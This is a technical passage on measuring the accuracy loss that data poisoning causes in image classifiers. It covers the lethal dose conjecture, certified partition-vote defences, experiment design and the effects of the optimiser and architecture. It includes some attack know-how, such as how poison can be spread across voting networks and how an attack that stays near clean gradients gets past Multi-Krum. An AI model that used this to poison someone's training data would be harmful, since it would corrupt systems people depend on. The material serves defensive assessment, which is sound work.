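- **Naming the groups.** The learner can already sort images perfectly into c groups and only has to find out which label belongs to which group. It needs on the order of c examples, and the lethal dose is on the order of N/c.
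- **Pure memorisation.** There are m unrelated inputs, and the label of one reveals nothing about the others. The learner needs on the order of m examples. Each input appears about N/m times, so an attacker can erase what the data reveal about one of them by changing about that many examples.
- **Bell-shaped clouds.** The examples of each class are scattered around a centre, and the right answer is the class with the nearest centre. The dose is on the order of NΔ/c, where Δ is near zero if the two nearest centres are almost equally far away and near 1 if one is much closer.

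A more general argument supports the same pattern. Suppose two possible worlds have different correct answers, and an attacker can make data from one look like data from the other by changing a share s of the N examples. A learner then needs on the order of 1/s clean examples to tell the worlds apart, and the attacker needs about sN changes. The product of these two numbers is about N for any s. The disputed image in the malicious-noise proof is an example, with s equal to the image's share of the data.

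If the conjecture is true, no defence can beat the partition vote by more than a constant factor. Splitting N examples into parts of size n gives N/n networks. If each network is right often enough to give the correct class a clear lead, the number of changes the vote withstands is a fixed fraction of N/n. Any larger improvement would have to come from networks that learn from fewer examples.

Wang and colleagues tested this with stronger data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, networks reached about the same accuracy with half as many images, so the training set could be split into twice as many parts. The vote then withstood roughly twice as many poisoned examples at a similar certified accuracy. On a dataset of German traffic signs, the networks needed only a quarter to a third of the images, and the number of poisoned examples the vote withstood more than tripled. These results confirm that networks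 that learn from fewer images make better defences. They do not test the harder half of the conjecture, that no other defence could tolerate much more poisoning, which remains unproved for neural networks on real images.

A defence based on nearest neighbours seemed to be a counterexample, because it tolerated far more poison than the vote when low ordinary accuracy was acceptable. Wang and colleagues replaced the networks in the vote with a similar nearest-neighbour method that used the same hand-designed image features. The vote then became about as robust as the nearest-neighbour defence, whose advantage had come from needing less data.

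### Reading the gap between the floor and real attacks

The Gradient Canceling attack was also tested against the partition vote on MNIST, at a poison ratio of 0.008, or about 480 images for the full training set. The table shows the results for the small convolutional network.

| | One network | Vote of 1,200 | Vote of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without poison | 99.13% | 95.53% | 93.15% |
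| Points lost to the attack | 2.77 | 1.66 | 1.52 |
| Accuracy under attack | 96.36% | 93.87% | 91.63% |
| Certified accuracy | none | 47.22% | 50.01% |

For the vote of 1,200 networks, the proof guarantees at least 47% accuracy, and accuracy under the attack was 94%, so the worst possible accuracy lies between those figures. An assessor should report both and not treat either as a forecast, because a stronger attack or a better proof would narrow the range.

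Much of the gap probably arises because certified accuracy lets the attacker choose different poison for each test image and use the whole poisoning budget each time. A real attacker has to choose one set of poison for all the images. Koh and Liang's attack on the dog-and-fish network also used different poison for each test image, so its high success rate does not translate into an equal loss of accuracy. The Lethal Dose Conjecture also concerns single images, so a dose that is lethal for one image may hardly affect average accuracy.

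*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* measures this effect for a single added or removed example on CIFAR-10. With 50 parts, 67.9% of test images were certified individually, but no single change could push overall accuracy below 68.8%. The calculation requires a lot of computation for larger numbers of changes, so the gap between the two figures at 480 changes is unknown.

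The attack may also have been weaker than possible, because Gradient Canceling targets the weights of one network rather than the vote of several. An attacker who knows the rule that assigns images to parts could spread the poison across the networks where it would do the most damage.

The undefended network did better under this attack than either vote did. Splitting the data into 1,200 parts lowered accuracy by 3.6 points and prevented 1.1 points of loss from the attack. The vote is therefore a poor choice for a victim who expects only attacks like this one. It makes more sense for a victim willing to give up several points of everyday accuracy for a guaranteed minimum, which the undefended network lacks.

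## Measuring the accuracy loss and comparing it with the predictions

An assessor who can train networks can test a prediction by poisoning a dataset and measuring how far accuracy falls. The measured loss depends on the experimental set-up as well as on the poison. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) notes that research on poisoned image classifiers had no standard metric for comparing attacks, and explores how sensitive the results are to the set-up. A badly chosen baseline or test set can make accuracy appear to fall when it hasn't, or hide a fall of 80 percentage points.

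### The clean baseline and its error bars

The first step is to train the network on clean data with several random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the images. The clean and poisoned networks need identical training settings. Lu and colleagues insisted on this in 2022 because a network that trains for fewer steps may not have finished learning. In the MNIST experiments of *Let the Neurons Die*, for example, the clean network was 92.96% accurate after one epoch and 95.93% after five. Comparing a poisoned network after one epoch with a clean one after five would therefore show a loss of about 3 percentage points even if the poison had no effect.

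A negative accuracy loss can be a sign that the clean and poisoned results come from different settings. In one comparison by Lu and colleagues, an older attack appeared to raise a convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST from 99.13% to 99.55%. The choice of test images would explain a difference of only about 0.1 percentage points. Lu and colleagues could not fit this attack into their common training procedure, so the two figures may come from different settings.

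The choice of test images matters because a finite test set gives only an estimate of accuracy. If a network classifies a share a of all possible images correctly, its score on N test images has a standard error of

√(a(1 − a)/N).

The standard error is 0.27 percentage points for a network with 92% accuracy tested on 10,000 images. About two thirds of test sets of this size would give a score within 0.27 points of the true accuracy.

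The formula applies to one trained network, so it leaves out the variation between training runs, where a different seed produces different weights and a different score on the same images. The assessor has to estimate this variation from repeated runs and combine the two errors by adding their squares and taking the square root. For example, Lu and colleagues report that their attack lowered a small convolutional network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.29 points, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points over three runs. The network's accuracy under attack was 65%, so the standard error from testing on 10,000 images is 0.48 points, about five times the standard deviation between runs.

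Three runs also give only a rough idea of the spread, because a standard deviation estimated from three values is uncertain by about 50%. Bouaziz and colleagues used four runs per setting, and Müller and colleagues used five. Muñoz-González and colleagues repeated their test on five separate splits of the data, so their results also vary with the choice of training images.

It is better to plot every run as a separate point, because an average can hide the results of individual runs. When Bouaziz and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 1% poison, three of the four runs diverged (training broke down). If the fourth run had reached 65% accuracy and the others 10%, the average would be 24%, an accuracy that none of the four networks had.

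### Which poison shares to test

The grid of poison shares should start at zero and extend to shares where the competing predictions clearly differ, because measurements at small shares may not distinguish a proportional loss from a quadratic one. Suppose the network loses 0.9 points at λ = 1% and 3.0 points at λ = 3%, and each measured loss has a standard error of 0.6 points. The measured loss then grows as λ to the power ln(3.0/0.9)/ln 3, or about 1.1, which is close to proportional. If the true losses were 0.3 and 3.6 points, each one standard error away, the power would be about 2.3, which is closer to quadratic. Extrapolating from the measured loss at λ = 3%, the proportional rule predicts a loss of 10 points at λ = 10% and the quadratic rule predicts 33, so one more measurement there would distinguish them.

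With random poison, each run needs a fresh draw of wrong labels. If every run uses the same draw, the spread between runs looks too small because it leaves out the variation between draws.

The assessor also has to decide what to hold fixed as the poison share grows. If the total stays fixed, poison replaces clean images, and part of the loss comes from having fewer of them. A third network, trained only on the remaining clean images, separates the two effects:

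accuracy loss = (A_all − A_rest) + (A_rest − A_poisoned).

Here A_all is the accuracy after training on all the clean images, A_rest is the accuracy after training on the clean images that remain, and A_poisoned is the accuracy after training on the remaining images and the poison. The first bracket is the accuracy lost because clean images are missing, and the second is the accuracy lost because of the poison. The second can be negative, because the network may still learn something from slightly altered images.

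If the number of clean images stays fixed, adding poisoned images enlarges the training set and increases the number of training steps per epoch. At ρ = 1, the poisoned network takes twice as many steps as the baseline in the same number of epochs. A baseline trained for the same number of steps shows whether the extra steps affect accuracy. Another useful control adds the same number of harmless images instead of poisoned ones. Bouaziz and colleagues, for instance, compared their attacks with images made of random pixel values.

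### Retraining from scratch

Each grid point requires new networks trained from random weights on the full training set. Attacks tend to look stronger on small subsets, and continuing to train a finished network on poisoned data measures only how quickly that network deteriorates.

Fine-tuning can differ even more from full training. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) notes that developers in industry commonly freeze a pretrained network's convolutional layers and train only a linear classifier on the features they produce. Poison can't affect the frozen layers, so an experiment with this setup measures the vulnerability of a linear model, which may differ from that of a whole network. On MNIST, the 2022 attack by Lu and colleagues lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 2.79 points and that of a convolutional network by 1.11. To check whether a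 reported loss was measured with frozen layers, one can compare the first-layer filters before and after training. If they are identical, those filters did not learn from the poisoned data.

Retraining also reveals when poison works only against a fixed network. When Lu and colleagues computed poison without simulating the victim's retraining, it lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 0.05 points and that of a fully connected network by 0.02. When they accounted for retraining, the losses were 2.79 and 1.50 points.

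### A test set with verified labels

A common mistake is to set aside validation images after the data have been poisoned. Validation accuracy is then too high if the attacker altered the images, and usually too low if the labels are wrong. A gap of several percentage points between validation accuracy and accuracy on independently checked images is a warning sign of either problem.

Checking the labels of a few hundred test images by hand is enough to put a useful bound on the rate of label errors. If a random sample of 300 test labels contains no errors, the error rate in the whole test set is below 1% with 95% confidence, since 0.99^300 is about 5%.

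Using a clean validation set can make the accuracy loss look too small if the real victim would not have one. Bouaziz and colleagues tested each network with the weights from the epoch with the highest validation accuracy, which is the right measure for a victim who can tell when to stop training. For other victims, accuracy at the end of training is more realistic. The two figures can differ greatly, since Bouaziz and colleagues also found that early stopping limited the damage. An assessor should record both for every run.

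### Losses in individual classes

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) trained a convolutional network to recognise six types of vehicle from spectrograms (pictures of sound). Relabelling some trucks as cars made the network fail on a class even though fewer than 0.5% of the training labels were wrong. Such a failure can have little effect on overall accuracy. If a class makes up 2% of the data, 0.5% of all labels equals a quarter of that class's labels, but misclassifying all of the class lowers overall accuracy by only 2 points.

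Poison aimed at one class can also reduce accuracy on the others. Smutny (2025) trained a four-layer convolutional network on 500 MNIST images per digit, varying how many images of one digit were poisoned and how strongly the attack altered them, and averaged each result over three runs. Overall accuracy fell as either increased, and the attack succeeded more often with more poisoned images, even at a perturbation size of 0.01. Accuracy fell steadily on the other nine digits but erratically on the target digit. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, altering bird images hardly affected the other classes. Smutny cautions that the curves apply only to the kind of perturbation tested.

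The erratic curve may be partly due to the small number of test images. Smutny tested 250 images per digit, so at 95% accuracy the standard error is 1.4 points for the target digit and 0.5 for the other nine combined. With 1,000 images per class, the standard error at 92% accuracy is still 0.86 points. Even if all ten classes lose the same amount of accuracy, the one with the largest measured loss will typically look about one and a half standard errors worse than average. An assessor who picks out the worst class should therefore confirm its loss on new test images.

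### Comparing predictions with a measurement

All the numbers in the following example are invented. A ten-class network has a clean accuracy of 92%, averaged over five seeds. The assessor then changes 20% of the training labels at random, spreading the errors evenly over the wrong classes, and trains five new networks. If they memorise their labels, their accuracy should be

0.92 × 0.8 + 0.08 × 0.2/9 = 73.8%.

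If the networks average the labels, their accuracy should stay close to 92%. Their measured average accuracy on 10,000 verified test images is 82%, a loss of 10 percentage points.

Because both sets of networks face the same test images, only the images on which they disagree contribute to the sampling error. In a typical pair of networks, suppose that 1,250 images are correct only before poisoning and 250 only after it. The standard error of the loss is then

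√(1,250 + 250 − 1,000²/10,000)/10,000 = 0.37 points.

The standard deviation between seeds is 0.3 points for the clean networks and 1.0 for the poisoned ones. With five runs of each, this variation adds a standard error of √(0.3²/5 + 1.0²/5) = 0.47 points. The combined standard error is √(0.37² + 0.47²), or about 0.6 points, so both predictions are more than ten standard errors from the measurement. More test images would reduce only the 0.37-point error, while more training runs would mainly reduce the 0.47-point error.

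A likely explanation is that the networks have memorised some of the wrong labels. The loss is 55% of the 18.2 points that full memorisation would cause. The assessor knows which labels are wrong and can measure what share of them the networks reproduce. If that share is about 55%, the networks are between no memorisation and full memorisation. Their accuracy should then have been higher earlier in training, and should fall towards 74% if training continues.

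If the networks reproduce hardly any wrong labels, the loss has another cause. Having fewer correct labels can't explain it. On the learning curve fitted earlier to CIFAR-10, losing a fifth of the clean images multiplies the error rate by 1.17, which lowers accuracy by only 1.4 points here. The assessor should recheck the test labels next, since an averaging network with 92% accuracy would also score 82% if 11% of the test labels were wrong. More than half of its apparent mistakes would then be correct answers.

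A measurement at one flip rate is not enough to test the partial-memorisation explanation, because the explanation's 55% constant comes from that measurement. The table adds two more invented results.

| Flip rate | Memorising | Averaging | 55% memorised | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.9% | 92% | 87.0% | 87.4% |
| 20% | 73.8% | 92% | 82.0% (fitted) | 82.0% |
| 40% | 55.6% | 92% | 72.0% | 66.1% |

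Assuming a constant share of memorised wrong labels gives an accurate prediction at a flip rate of 10%, but the predicted accuracy is 6 points too high at 40%. The networks would have to memorise 71% of the wrong labels to produce the accuracy measured at 40%. The share memorised therefore grows with the flip rate, and a forecast for 60% based on a constant share would be too high.

Measurements can sometimes rule out a prediction. Lu and colleagues added 3% of images with systematically changed labels to CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 lost 0.16 points. The memorising rule predicts a loss of about 2.5 points, and the standard error from the test images is about 0.3. Full memorisation is therefore implausible, unless the added images were copies of clean ones, in which case the network could not have fitted both labels.

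Predictions that are not curves can go on the same plot. The reachability threshold for crafted poison is a vertical line at one poison ratio. Losses measured at lower ratios do not contradict it, because the threshold applies only to particular weights. A certified accuracy is a lower bound, so if a network trained by the certified method scores below it on the same test images, either the experiment or the certificate contains a mistake.

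### How the optimiser changes the loss

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can determine whether an attack destroys a network or only delays its training. Bouaziz and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, using a convolutional network with 1.6 million weights and an attacker who computed new poison at every step. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights in proportion to the gradient of each batch, 1% poison made three of four runs diverge. Adam, another common optimiser, scales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients, so a very large gradient can't cause an equally large step. The table shows the results with Adam for the same attack.

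| Poison share λ | Best validation accuracy | Epoch in which the network reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.1% | 4 |
| 1% | 66.3% | 6 |
| 5% | 66.3% | 7 |
| 10% | 65.7% | 10 |
| 20% | 62.1% | 22 |

With 10% of the training data poisoned, the network lost only 1.4 points of accuracy but needed more than twice as many epochs to train. If training had stopped after four epochs, the measured accuracy loss would have included the effect of this delay, so the assessor should plot accuracy against training time before choosing where to stop.

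Adam did not protect the network against an attacker who could send gradients directly, as a participant in distributed training might. Such an attacker reduced accuracy to about 10% with 1% of the contributions. Adam therefore protected the network only when the attacker had to express the harmful gradient as an image.

Another option is to replace the average of a batch's gradients with a rule that discards suspicious ones. Bouaziz and colleagues used Multi-Krum, which averages only the gradients closest to their neighbours, and set it to tolerate 10% poison. At poison shares of 1% and 5%, it let through at most 0.02% of the poisoned images meant to reverse the network's learning directly. But it let through more than 90% of the poisoned images from an attack designed to stay close to the clean gradients, and a 5% share of this poison drastically reduced accuracy. Overall, the rule made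 the network more robust but slightly reduced its clean accuracy.

### The order of the images

Reordering the training images can lower accuracy even if every image and label is clean. In a network that sets negative sums to zero, a unit whose sum is negative for every image receives no gradient, so it may stop learning permanently. *Let the Neurons Die* describes an attack that places a few images first in the training order to push units towards this state. The test used a fully connected network on MNIST, so the size of the effect may differ in a convolutional network.

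With 100 of the 60,000 images in chosen positions, accuracy after five epochs was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% in the ordinary order. This loss of 0.89 points is about three times the standard error from the test images. But the loss was 0.54 points with 20 images in chosen positions and only 0.26 with 50, and the experiment used a single seed. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of these differences comes from the attack. The result is also a reason to vary both the shuffling and the starting weights between seeds.

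Adding images did far more damage than reordering them. *Let the Neurons Die* also reports the effect of adding 200 computed images, all labelled with the same digit, or 0.33% of the training set. For nine of the ten digits, one version of this attack left accuracy at about 86% to 88% after five epochs. When the attacker added 200 images for every digit, 2,000 in all, accuracy was back near the clean level by the third epoch. A curve based only on the share of poisoned data would not predict that ten times as much poison would do less lasting harm.

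A loss of 8 to 10 points on MNIST is close to the loss from misclassifying every image of one digit, since each digit makes up 9% to 11% of the test set. In a second version of the attack, accuracy for one condition jumped from about 87% to about 94% in a single epoch, which could happen if the network suddenly began to recognise a digit it had been misclassifying. Measuring accuracy for each digit would test this explanation.

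### Regularisation tuned before or after poisoning

Earlier studies disagreed about whether regularisation protects against poison. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) argues that the answer depends on when the developer sets its strength. In the paper's method, the developer penalises the squares or absolute values of the weights and chooses the penalty's strength after the data are poisoned, using a small trusted set to judge the result. The attacker anticipates this choice, so the method computes the poison and the penalty together. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) had already analysed the question as a two-level problem of this kind. In the 2023 experiments, penalties tuned this way significantly reduced the error that poison caused in logistic regression and deep networks, without harming performance.

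Anyone reporting a measured accuracy loss needs to note whether the victim adjusted the training settings. Bouaziz and colleagues fixed the learning rate at the value that worked best without poison, which represents a victim who suspects nothing. An assessor who retunes the settings for each share of poisoned data measures the loss of a victim who has some trusted data. The assessor then has to tune the clean baseline on the same trusted data, or the poisoned networks will have an advantage that the baseline lacks.

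Data augmentation, another form of regularisation, does not necessarily help against crafted poison. Lu and colleagues tried MaxUp, which makes several randomly altered copies of each image and trains on the copy with the highest loss. The convolutional network lost 1.11 points of accuracy on MNIST with or without it.

### Comparing architectures

The way the loss is expressed can change which of two networks is more robust. On CIFAR-10, the 2022 attack by Lu and colleagues lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 points and a small convolutional network's by 4.29. The ResNet-18 still lost a slightly smaller fraction of its accuracy, because it started at 95% and the small network at 69%. However, the ResNet-18's error rate more than doubled, while the small network's rose by only 14%. Readers can calculate all three measures if a study reports the clean accuracy along with the loss.

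The most damaging attack can also change with the architecture, so a single attack is a poor basis for ranking architectures. Bouaziz and colleagues repeated their experiments on a small vision transformer, which relates patches of an image to one another instead of sliding filters over it. They trained it with Adam. The attack that had made the convolutional network diverge under SGD only slowed the transformer's training. Two other attacks, which had at most slightly slowed the convolutional network's training at 1% poison, reduced the transformer to chance accuracy at high enough poison shares.

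Differences between models can be much larger outside neural networks. *Outlier-oriented poisoning attack* (2025) tested older methods by relabelling the examples furthest from the class boundaries. With 15% of a small iris flower dataset poisoned, accuracy fell by 12% for decision trees and by 56% for a simple probabilistic classifier. The paper also reports that accuracy fell less in datasets with more classes, and that unequal class sizes made the damage worse. But its three datasets, of flowers, handwritten digits and skin images, differ in more than the number of classes. To isolate the effect of the number of classes in a convolutional network, an assessor could train on two, five and ten classes of the same dataset, with the same number of images per class.
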